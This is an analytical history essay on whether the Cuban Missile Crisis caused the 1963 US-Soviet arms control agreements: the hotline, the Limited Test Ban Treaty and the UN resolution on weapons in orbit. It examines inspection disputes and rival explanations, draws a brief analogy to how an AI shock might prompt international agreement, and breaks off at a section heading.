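# Did the Cuban Missile Crisis Cause the 1963 Arms Control Agreements?

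## The agreements of 1963 and what it would mean for the crisis to have caused them

In the twelve months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on three measures to reduce the nuclear danger between them. They set up a direct line of communication between Washington and Moscow, joined Britain in a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and backed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Years of earlier disarmament talks had achieved little. The crisis is a plausible cause because the agreements followed so soon after it, but historians and participants have offered several other explanations. The answer also bears on whether an AI shock (a sudden, widely noticed accident, attack or confrontation involving AI that alarms governments) would lead to an international agreement.

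### The crisis and the three agreements

In mid-October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites being built in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach most of the United States. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy revealed the discovery on television and announced a naval blockade of the island, which the government called a quarantine. His advisers prepared air strikes and an invasion in case the blockade failed. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot. The next day the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

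The first agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), created the hotline. American and Soviet delegates signed it in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. A telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected the two capitals, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. On the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

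A test ban had been under negotiation, on and off, since the 1950s, but the talks had repeatedly stalled over how to detect cheating. Kimball and Boese recount in a 2003 essay, later republished as *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections on Soviet soil. The two governments then argued over the number of inspections. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced at American University in Washington that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a treaty that would not cover underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July, with the diplomat Averell Harriman leading for the United States and the minister Lord Hailsham for Britain.

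The negotiators took ten days to agree on the text, which they initialled on 25 July, nearly nine months after the end of the crisis. The three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October.

A week later, on 17 October, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), without a vote. In it, the member states welcomed the two powers' stated intention not to station nuclear weapons in space and called on every state to refrain from doing so. The resolution was an appeal with no binding force, which makes it a considerably weaker act of arms control than the treaty.

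### What the treaty forbids and what it allows

The 1963 test ban treaty, called both the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, has five short articles. Each party promises not to test nuclear weapons, or set off "any other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and not to encourage or take part in such explosions elsewhere. The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover blasts for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. George Ball, then Acting Secretary of State, told Kennedy in a report that the treaty included these blasts because nobody could easily tell them from weapon tests without additional controls. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes the report.

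The treaty allows underground tests, provided only that they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It does not limit the number or size of these tests or restrict which nuclear weapons governments can design, build and deploy, and it creates no inspection body.

The treaty has unlimited duration, but leaving it is easy on paper. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with nuclear testing have endangered its supreme interests. Amending the treaty is much harder, because it requires the consent of all three original parties and a majority of all parties. When other states tried in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the amendment.

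Other governments joined quickly. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), the official British print, lists more than eighty that signed in London alone between 8 August and 9 October 1963. France and China never signed. The treaty remains in force in 2026, but the 1996 treaty meant to ban all nuclear tests has still not entered into force, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* confirms.

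### Kinds of ban and ways of checking them

Governments argued over two kinds of test ban, and much confusion about 1963 comes from not distinguishing them. A comprehensive ban would have ended all nuclear tests, including underground tests. A three-environment ban, such as the 1963 treaty, ends tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. A moratorium is a pause in testing without a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed one from November 1958 until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed two weeks later.

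The practical difference between the two designs is how easily other countries can detect the tests they ban. An explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders, where other countries can collect it. A well-contained underground explosion may give outsiders little more than a tremor to detect. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could achieve. They concluded that about 170 control posts could pick up atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and nine in ten underground tests down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

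Detecting a tremor did not always reveal its cause, though, because some small earthquakes look much like small bombs on a seismograph. The United States and Britain therefore wanted on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors would visit to find out whether a tremor was an earthquake or a secret test. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. For much of the negotiation his government held that national means of detection were enough, meaning each state's own instruments and intelligence, used from outside the other's territory. The negotiators also discussed black boxes, sealed and unmanned seismic stations proposed in 1962 as a partial substitute for inspectors, but these did not settle the dispute. The United States eventually indicated that it could accept a minimum of seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

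A three-environment ban avoided the dispute over inspectors, because both sides agreed that they could police those environments with the systems they already had. An explanation of the 1963 treaty therefore has to account for why they chose that design over a comprehensive ban, as well as why they were willing to sign a treaty at all.

### Four meanings of "caused"

The claim that the missile crisis caused the agreements could mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

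People who say the crisis caused the agreements might mean that it was necessary, meaning that without it the agreements would not have happened in the period in question. Suppose that without the crisis the three powers would have signed a test ban in 1965. Then the crisis was necessary for a treaty in 1963 but not for one in the 1960s. So a claim of necessity means little until it specifies a period. Testing the claim requires asking what efforts were already under way before October 1962 and whether they would have continued.

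A different claim is that the crisis was sufficient, meaning that the fear it caused was enough to bring agreement given the conditions of late 1962, when leaders were already interested and proposals were already written. The months after the crisis fit this claim poorly. The talks stalled over inspections again, and Khrushchev, according to Burr and Montford, rejected a three-environment ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963. That fear may have taken half a year to change policy in both governments, but the longer the delay, the more likely it is that something else made the difference.

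A more modest claim is that agreement was coming anyway and the crisis made it happen sooner. This is probably the easiest of the four claims to believe. It could be true even if the crisis was a fairly minor influence that moved the date by only a few months.

Finally, the crisis might have shaped the content of the agreements. Two governments that had just come close to war would have an evident use for a quick way to talk to each other, which the hotline gave them. The test ban is less clearly a response to the crisis, because a ban on explosions in the open air would not have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba or helped Kennedy and Khrushchev understand each other once the missiles were there. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments name disarmament and an end to radioactive contamination as their aims, and they do not mention the danger of accidental war. The preamble is weak evidence,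 since preambles are often full of conventional sentiments, but it does not read like a direct response to Cuba.

The crisis may have hastened the hotline agreement without supplying the idea for it. Both governments had included better communication between their leaders in disarmament proposals before the crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July. But according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the crisis "compellingly" underscored the need for prompt, direct contact. Within seven weeks of the Soviet climbdown, American diplomats were urging a communications link as something the two sides could agree on separately from everything else. This evidence doesn't settle whether the hotline would have come later without the crisis.

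The answer may differ among the three agreements. The U.S. Department of State's narrative of the test ban negotiations never mentions Cuba. This omission is little evidence against the crisis's influence, because the narrative is mostly about verification and attributes the uneven progress of the talks to general swings in East-West relations, which surely included the missile crisis. Still, the crisis fairly clearly influenced the hotline, and that does not show that it influenced the treaty as much.

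The distinctions also determine what we can infer about AI. The 1962 crisis supports the forecast that an AI shock will bring an agreement only if the crisis was close to sufficient for the 1963 agreements. It supports the gloomier view that governments will not agree until such a shock arrives only if it was necessary for them. If the crisis only changed when the agreements were reached, it supports neither view.

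### The competing explanations

The catalyst account holds that the missile crisis was the decisive cause of the agreements. Kimball and Boese lean towards it when they describe both superpowers as eager to ease tensions after Cuba, but in the same sentence they also give public anger over atmospheric testing as a reason.

Some historians, however, stress that the United States had already suggested a three-environment ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the crisis can hardly have supplied the treaty's content. Others credit fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from open-air tests. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, states flatly that protests against the effects of testing led to the ban.

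Another explanation is the Soviet Union's quarrel with communist China, which was developing its own bomb. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* reproduces part of a telegram of 18 July 1963, sent during the Moscow talks, in which Harriman judged that this battle was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" and that Khrushchev meant to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. This mainly explains why the Soviets acted when they did, and Harriman was guessing at the motives of a man he was negotiating with.

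Another explanation centers on Germany. In this view, the test ban was one part of a wider settlement in Europe, and Moscow most wanted assurance that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. Another view is that the treaty passed because it restricted both sides little, since they could keep developing weapons underground. Some accounts credit scientists and private go-betweens who carried ideas between the governments when official talks were stuck. Several of these explanations could be true together. The catalyst account is seriously weakened only if one of them, or some combination, would have produced the same agreements at about the same time without missiles in Cuba.

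## The view that the crisis was the decisive cause

People who had worked for Kennedy were the first to argue that the crisis brought about the 1963 agreements. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, gave one of the strongest versions of this view. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arthur Schlesinger, 1986*, he said that the crisis forced Kennedy and Khrushchev to "stare down the nuclear abyss" and left them "absolutely persuaded" that they had to bring the arms race under control. He described the test ban as a result of the crisis, and said that its resolution had made Kennedy's American University speech possible.

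Schlesinger added that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had held this view of the arms race for some time. So even by Schlesinger's account, the crisis changed the minds of at most two of the three leaders who made the treaty.

### From memoirs to textbooks

By 1986 the account was more than twenty years old. Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, had published long memoirs of the presidency in 1965, and both treated the thaw of 1963 as a sequel to the crisis. Schlesinger wrote that Kennedy's handling of it might become a "turning point" between East and West. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chapter by a later critic of Kennedy, quotes this passage and rejects it, arguing that going to the brink of nuclear war was irresponsible. That criticism doesn't undermine the catalyst account, because a reckless gamble can frighten two leaders as much as a wise one.

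In 1981 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, published a book on the test ban that drew on his diary. The book starts with the negotiations of the 1950s and shows how much of the argument over inspection predated the crisis.

All three men admired Kennedy and had served him, which is a reason for some caution. Schlesinger himself told his interviewer that everyone's memory is self-serving and that historians have to check it against the documents.

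Textbooks and reference works repeated a shorter version of the account. Richard Smoke's 1984 introduction to American nuclear policy describes a "jolting" realization after Cuba that ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that the hotline followed the crisis by a few months. The shortest versions present the hotline and the test ban together as immediate results of the crisis, which makes evidence that the crisis led to the hotline look like evidence that it led to the test ban too.

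More recent writers treat the crisis as one cause among several. In *Crises as Catalysts*, a 2022 essay about the war in Ukraine, Buchleiter argues that the brush with nuclear war "jolted" both leaders into restarting the test ban talks, and hopes that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats might eventually have a similar effect. But Buchleiter also credits the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration set up in 1961 and which had worked on a ban without inspectors before the crisis. On this account, the crisis created an opportunity that officials were prepared to use, which is a more modest claim than the title suggests. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) aims to shift the focus from the crisis to newly independent states and the peace movement. It still lists the lessons of Cuba among three factors that moved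 events toward a ban, along with foreign opposition to atmospheric testing and the wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

Newly opened archives began to complicate this account in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In the spring of 1992, the journal *Problems of Communism* printed secret letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the State Department later published more of the correspondence. The letters showed how far the two leaders had got with the test ban before the crisis. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a letter of 28 September 1962, the Soviet premier took up an American suggestion that they try to reach an agreement by 1 January 1963. Before the U-2 photographed the missiles, Kennedy answered in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that they were "nearer to agreement on this issue than on others".

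Some of this evidence had been in print since 1969 in *Thirteen Days*, the memoir of the crisis by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. The book is probably the most dramatic account of how close the world came to war. In its opening pages, Robert Kennedy recalls that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had called some weeks before the crisis to say that Moscow would sign an atmospheric test ban if the two sides could reach certain agreements on underground testing.

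The crisis could still have been a catalyst, since the two governments had come close to agreement before and failed. But this evidence rules out the simpler claim that Kennedy and Khrushchev began to want arms control because the crisis frightened them.

### What the leaders wrote on 27 and 28 October

The best evidence for a connection between the crisis and the treaty dates from the crisis itself. On 27 October, the most dangerous day, Khrushchev offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Near the end of this message, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he wrote that a settlement over Cuba would be a good beginning and could make a nuclear test ban easier to reach. He said the two questions were separate and the governments could settle them in parallel, but he wanted agreement on both to present humanity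 with "a fine gift". He thought the two sides' positions on testing were already "very close together".

This passage is evidence both for and against the view that the crisis was decisive. Khrushchev raised the test ban unprompted while the crisis was still going on, so the memoir writers did not invent the link afterwards. But he described the ban as nearly finished, and if he believed that, he didn't need the crisis to make him want it. He was also bargaining in public, with a copy to the head of the United Nations, and may have raised the ban because it was popular.

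Kennedy's answer that evening was cooler. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), he said he was interested in halting the arms race and would consider, with his allies, proposals for easing relations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. But work on the missile sites had to stop first. He warned that tying Cuba to wider questions of European and world security would make the crisis worse, and he did not mention a test ban.

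Kennedy's tone changed the next day, once Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw. In the passages on disarmament printed by the U.S. Department of State, Khrushchev wished to "continue the exchange of views" on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy replied that perhaps now, "as we step back from danger", they could make real progress. He wanted to give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons "on earth and in outer space" and to the test ban, and offered to talk urgently, at Geneva or elsewhere. Within hours of Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw, Kennedy had named the subjects of two of the three 1963 agreements. Neither man mentioned the subject of the third, a direct line between their capitals.

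Khrushchev also sent a confidential message that day, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), which *Problems of Communism* later printed. Most of it concerns the secret understanding about the missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, then returned it to Dobrynin because it put a bargain in writing. At the end, Khrushchev warned that the crisis "may repeat again" and that the two governments had to deal with the issues that contained "too much explosive material". This is perhaps the strongest evidence that the crisis changed Khrushchev's priorities, because he was writing privately and had only Kennedy to impress. However, the only region he named was Europe, and he did not mention nuclear tests.

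### How the crisis could have led to a treaty

People who hold the catalyst account tend to combine several mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most familiar explanation of how the crisis led to the agreements is fear. According to Schlesinger, Kennedy did not expect Khrushchev to start a nuclear war, but worried that someone further down the chain of command, on either side, would do something that neither leader had ordered. That worry explains why Kennedy wanted a hotline better than it explains why he wanted to stop nuclear tests. It explains the treaty only if he also believed that agreement on almost anything would make the two governments less dangerous to each other. He may well have believed that, but accounts of the crisis often leave this step out.

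Fear can also lead a government to build more weapons. Schlesinger recalled that a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Schlesinger called this the lesson Moscow drew, and a large Soviet missile program followed. This is in tension with his statement in the same interview that Khrushchev came out of the crisis determined to control the arms race.

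Another mechanism is trust. Schlesinger said that the leaders' private correspondence resumed after the crisis and that both then moved toward negotiation. But Kennedy had written before the crisis that he was glad to go on using the channel to communicate "privately and frankly", so the crisis did not create it. The crisis may have given each leader some experience of the other keeping a promise, since Khrushchev stayed silent about the deal over Turkey and Kennedy carried it out.

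However, the crisis began with a Soviet deception. According to Robert Kennedy, Dobrynin passed on Khrushchev's personal assurance that no ground-to-ground missiles would go to Cuba at the same meeting where he brought the offer on testing. Discovering such a large deception gave Washington good reason to insist on inspecting Soviet territory, as it did in the following months.

The crisis may also have strengthened Kennedy politically at home. In the autumn of 1962 Republicans were accusing him of doing too little about Cuba, and Senator Homer Capehart of Indiana suggested military action. After Kennedy had forced the missiles out, it was harder to call him weak for negotiating. That seems right, but Kimball and Boese recount that he still had to promise vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories to win the grudging support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

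Finally, Khrushchev may have needed a success. He had publicly withdrawn his missiles and could not boast of the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Buchleiter counts this apparent surrender among the reasons Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. If he signed the treaty to repair his prestige, the crisis was still a cause of it, whether or not anyone had learned anything about the dangers of nuclear war. But any popular agreement would have served that purpose, and he had already written of a test ban as a gift to humanity on 27 October, the day before he retreated.

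### What theories of learning predict

*Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate honors thesis at Emory University, surveys political scientists' theories of when a crisis changes a leader's mind and applies them to Khrushchev. In these theories, leaders adapt when they change tactics in response to new information, and learn when they change their beliefs about their country's interests or about cause and effect in world politics. Khrushchev learned if he stopped believing that nuclear threats were a tolerable way to win concessions, but only adapted if he gave up nuclear bluff because the Americans had more missiles in 1962. If he had only adapted, he might have gone back to bluffing once he had caught up.

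Andrew Bennett, who studied Soviet military interventions, thinks that leaders give great weight to their latest success or failure, so policy swings back and forth. By this theory, Khrushchev would have turned from threats to concessions after Cuba, and back to threats when the concessions failed. Dan Reiter thinks that beliefs are more rigid and shift only after a formative event, such as a war or a grave crisis. If he is right, Khrushchev's new attitude should have survived a disappointment or two. Others, including Jeffrey Checkel and Peter Hall, describe social learning, in which experts with enough standing persuade leaders to see things differently. In that case, the crisis might have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to listen, but experts would have done the persuading.

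Khrushchev's behavior fits Reiter's theory somewhat better than Bennett's. He offered a few inspections in December 1962, failed to get a treaty for them, and later withdrew the offer, which looks like the start of a swing back toward threats. But he then settled for a different treaty instead.

Weil reaches a similar conclusion in a thesis that treats each year from 1955 to 1963 as a separate case. For each year, Weil asks whether Khrushchev's bargaining was coercive or accommodating, then looks for signs of changed beliefs in memoirs and Soviet records. Weil compares learning with rival explanations such as the nuclear balance, domestic politics and the quarrel with China, and finds that the missile crisis was the formative event. Khrushchev is a demanding test of the learning explanation because he was impulsive and Soviet doctrine encouraged leaders to keep up the pressure even when they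 were weak. A change in him should therefore count for more than a change in a more flexible politician.

Still, nine years is a small sample, with only one missile crisis and one year after it. The quarrel with China came fully into the open that same year, so comparing the years can't separate the two causes. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on inferring Khrushchev's beliefs from documents. Weil also mentions that George Bunn, an American arms control official, recalled the Soviets being quite accommodating in the test ban talks throughout the Berlin crisis that began with Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum. If Khrushchev could threaten the West over Berlin while compromising on nuclear tests, his compromise in 1963 is not very good evidence that he had changed his beliefs.

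### The hotline

The three agreements of 1963 are a better test because they all followed the same crisis. If the crisis was decisive for an agreement, we should find a government that changed its position after October 1962 on a problem the crisis had exposed. The hotline clearly meets this condition.

Messages between Moscow and Washington did travel slowly during the crisis. At 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, 9:43 a.m. in Washington, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev, the first sign of a way out. According to the heading of the embassy's translation, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the White House received it at 9:15 that evening, about eleven and a half hours later. The embassy's telegram is timed at 7 p.m. in Moscow, so translation explains only a little over two hours of the delay. Time magazine understated such delays the following April when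 it reported that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours.

By the next day Kennedy's advisers had a second, tougher message, and had to ask one another which of Khrushchev's statements had come first. On 28 October both leaders got around the delays by making their messages public. Khrushchev had his answer read on the radio, and Kennedy explained in his reply, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that he was responding to the broadcast because the official text had not yet arrived.

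The idea of a direct link predated the crisis. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates the first, unsuccessful suggestion to 1958 or earlier. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament program to the United Nations that included a commission to study, among other risks, "failure of communication". The American and Soviet proposals of April and July 1962 went further, but both governments put them inside plans for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of success. *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet plan.

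Kennedy did not seem to think a direct line to Khrushchev was urgent either. On 23 July 1962, a week after the Soviet proposal, a reporter asked whether he was making progress toward a telephone line for emergencies. Kennedy replied that he had not done that and that communications were not the problem at present. "We understand each other, but we differ," he said (*The President's News Conference*, 1962).

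Three months later he had reason to think otherwise. On 12 December the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on the risk of war through "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". The paper's proposals included a communications link between capitals, no longer tied to general disarmament. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller notes that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. His source is Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. Time reported that the link would probably be a teletype because Kennedy feared that a few heated words over a telephone could lead to war. The line opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing.

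The crisis made both governments willing to act on the old idea of a hotline. Before October 1962, they had left it as part of broader plans that were making no progress. Within eight months of the crisis, they signed it as a separate agreement. Of the three agreements, this one shows the crisis's influence most clearly.

In April 1963, Soviet leaders accepted the hotline but would not compromise on the number of inspections, the issue that had stalled the test ban talks. Whatever they had learned from the crisis was enough for them to accept a measure that required little of them and let no foreigners onto Soviet territory, but not enough by itself for them to accept a comprehensive test ban on American terms.

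### The resolution on weapons in orbit

The UN resolution of October 1963 is much less closely connected to the crisis. On 5 September 1962, more than a month before the crisis, the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no program to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The main obstacle was that Soviet officials had tied limits on weapons in space to the removal of American bases abroad.

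The subject did come up as the crisis ended. Kennedy mentioned outer space in his message of 28 October, and the public *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* listed "spaceships, global rockets" among the dangers of the age. A global rocket was a missile that would travel through orbit to its target. But no agreement followed that winter or spring. Mexico submitted a draft treaty to the Geneva conference in June 1963. On 19 September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to reach an agreement with the United States. Kennedy welcomed this in his speech to the Assembly the next day, and the Assembly adopted the resolution within a month.

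Gromyko spoke eleven months after the missile crisis and only six weeks after he signed the test ban treaty, so the treaty is a much more likely cause of the change than the crisis. If the crisis led to the resolution, it did so mainly by first leading to the treaty. The resolution also required few concessions. The Americans had already said they had no plans to orbit such weapons, and no country had to admit inspectors.

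### The nine months before the treaty

The strongest evidence against the catalyst account is that the test ban talks failed soon after the crisis, when its influence should have been greatest. If both leaders had come out of the crisis "absolutely persuaded", it is hard to see why they could not agree on a number between three and seven inspections a year.

The usual reply is that learning takes time. Khrushchev expected a delay. In his confidential letter of 28 October, he wrote that he and Kennedy should take up the explosive issues, but "Not right away of course", since passions had to cool. The confrontation also continued into November. Kennedy lifted the blockade only on the 20th, when, as he told reporters in another 1962 news conference (*The President's News Conference*), Khrushchev had agreed to remove Soviet bombers from Cuba as well. A leader who has changed his mind must also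 persuade generals, colleagues and allies. Weil concedes that theories of learning have trouble explaining how what one person learns becomes state policy.

This reply has some merit, because there were steps along the way, such as Khrushchev's December letter, the Soviet acceptance of the hotline in April and Kennedy's speech in June. But nobody who makes the reply says how long the learning should take, so a treaty in January 1963 or in 1965 would also have fitted it. Schlesinger's own account of the spring also includes factors other than the crisis. He said that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, believed an initiative by Kennedy would help, and that this coincided with Kennedy's growing wish to make a public statement.

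Slow learning also fails to explain the direction in which Khrushchev moved. On inspections, he was further from the American position in July 1963 than in December 1962, because by July he refused to allow even one. But he had become willing to sign a treaty that did not ban underground tests. He had rejected such a treaty for months after the crisis, so an explanation of why he accepted it has to include something that happened in the spring or summer of 1963.

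## The view that the treaty was already on the table before the crisis

Most of the 1963 treaty had been drafted before the crisis. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before a U-2 photographed the missiles in Cuba, the United States and Britain presented the disarmament conference in Geneva with a draft treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The crisis came too late to have inspired that draft, and the treaty that the two governments signed with the Soviet Union a year later closely resembles it.

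Some people go further and argue that the two sides had nearly agreed to sign such a treaty. That claim is harder to judge because it depends on what they still disagreed about in October 1962, after four years of argument over how to detect underground tests.

### A compromise number of control posts

The Geneva experts of 1958 settled on 170 control posts as a compromise. Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110, with instruments to detect sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and tremors. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, wanted a network that could identify nine in ten underground explosions of one kiloton, and calculated that it would need about 650 posts. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how the British scientist William Penney then suggested 170 posts and several ships. This network would be less sensitive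 than the one the Americans wanted. It would leave most tremors as weak as a one-kiloton explosion unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit some of those sites.

The evidence behind this compromise was thin. The scientists had to estimate the tremors from underground explosions by extrapolating from a single American test, Rainier. James Fisk, the chief Western scientist, asked Washington whether the remaining risk was acceptable but could not get an answer. The diplomats nevertheless treated the number as fixed for the next three years.

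On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished their report, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. This led to the moratorium, and negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The first Western plan put 61 people at each post and barred citizens of the host country from the technical jobs. The network would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to supply most of the staff, and at first also wanted a veto over inspections.

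### New data and a smaller proposal

Within months, the Americans decided that the experts had been too optimistic. Data from further underground tests suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. American theorists also worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. By April 1960, American scientists who disagreed about almost everything else estimated that the 170 posts could reliably identify underground tests only above about 19 kilotons, even without decoupling.

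Burr and Montford describe this gloomier assessment as mistaken. It mostly was, although experiments with chemical explosives largely confirmed that decoupling would work. The Americans' worst error was to overestimate the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and they did not discover it until 1962. Meanwhile, Soviet officials suspected that the United States was using science as an excuse.

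The new data pushed Eisenhower toward a more limited ban. On 13 April 1959 he suggested to Khrushchev that they begin by banning tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometers, and extend the ban later as detection improved. This proposal covered only the lower atmosphere and included some international controls, though Burr and Montford count it among the American offers of a three-environment ban. The 1961 offer also covered only the atmosphere. The August 1962 offer was the only one with the same scope as the 1963 treaty.

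### The near-agreement of spring 1960

The negotiators came closer to agreeing on a different treaty in 1960. On 11 February the United States proposed to ban every kind of test it thought it could police, including underground tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans took to equal an explosion of about 19 kilotons in soft volcanic rock. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted this threshold, on condition that the three powers also stop smaller underground tests while their scientists studied how to detect them.

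This offer divided Eisenhower's advisers. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it because nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the moratorium on small tests. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that stationing international inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more to the United States than further testing. Eisenhower sided with Douglas, and on 29 March he and Macmillan announced that they would accept a voluntary moratorium of agreed length.

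Jacobson and Stein judged that by 12 May the two sides had a "mutually acceptable framework" for a treaty. They still disagreed about the number of inspections, the length of the moratorium and what would happen when it ended. The Soviet Union wanted the moratorium to last four or five years, which the Western governments thought too long. Many people expected the leaders to settle these questions at a summit in Paris on 16 May.

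On 1 May, however, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 over its territory. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed. On 27 May the Soviet delegate in Geneva announced that his country would do no research on detection after all, which embarrassed the Soviet scientists who had just presented a program for it.

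The damage done by the U-2 incident is easy to exaggerate, because the talks already faced a serious question about what would happen after the moratorium. The Americans would not promise to stop small underground tests for good unless they could detect such tests. Soviet scientists objected to American experiments on decoupling, perhaps because the results might have proved that some tests were undetectable. Still, the episode complicates both sides of the argument about 1963. It shows that two governments could agree on most of a treaty and then fail to conclude it, so the existence of a draft in 1962 did not make a treaty likely. It also shows that a confrontation could wreck arms control talks, so anyone who sees the missile crisis as a catalyst has to explain why a much worse confrontation had the opposite effect.

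### Twenty inspections, or three, or none

The hardest dispute to resolve was over on-site inspection. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting either 20 percent of all tremors that the network located above the threshold or 30 percent of those it could not identify. The Americans estimated that either formula would give about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet negotiators thought the number should be a political compromise, and on 26 July 1960 they finally proposed three.

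The Kennedy administration lowered the American figure in steps. In May 1961 it proposed 12 to 20 inspections a year, depending on how many large tremors occurred. By August 1962 Western delegates were asking for fewer than 12, and Joseph Godber, the British delegate, spoke of "a double handful at most". According to Burr and Montford, the administration thought that eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating. But the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of three in November 1961 and, as TIME summarized its position, said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

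| Date | Western figure per year | Soviet figure per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | About 8 to 10 | None |

Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 that more than three inspections would amount to espionage. His diplomats later said that the West wanted to collect military information, especially on targets. This fear may have been sincere. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In 1961 and 1962 he was still trying to persuade the West that Soviet missile forces were formidable, and foreigners traveling around the country might have seen evidence to the contrary.

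American officials also gave him some grounds for suspicion. Eisenhower and Douglas valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. In 1962 the Western governments insisted on choosing which Soviet tremors to investigate, because they wanted to use their own intelligence to pick the sites. They rejected a suggestion from Burma's delegate that an international commission make the choice.

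The American numbers also had less scientific basis than they appeared to have. Richard Latter told Congress in April 1960 that increasing the number of control posts in the Soviet Union from 21 to 25 would leave only about 20 Soviet earthquakes a year unidentified. Inspecting 30 percent of them would take six visits. According to later research, if the governments had adopted the magnitude 4.75 threshold, there would probably have been only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors above it each year. The United States had been demanding 12 to 20 inspections, so it could have had more inspections than suspicious events.

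The two sides could not easily have compromised on the number of inspections. By August 1962 the Soviet government objected to any compulsory inspection, so a lower American number did not bring agreement closer.

### The return to testing and the Soviet draft of 1961
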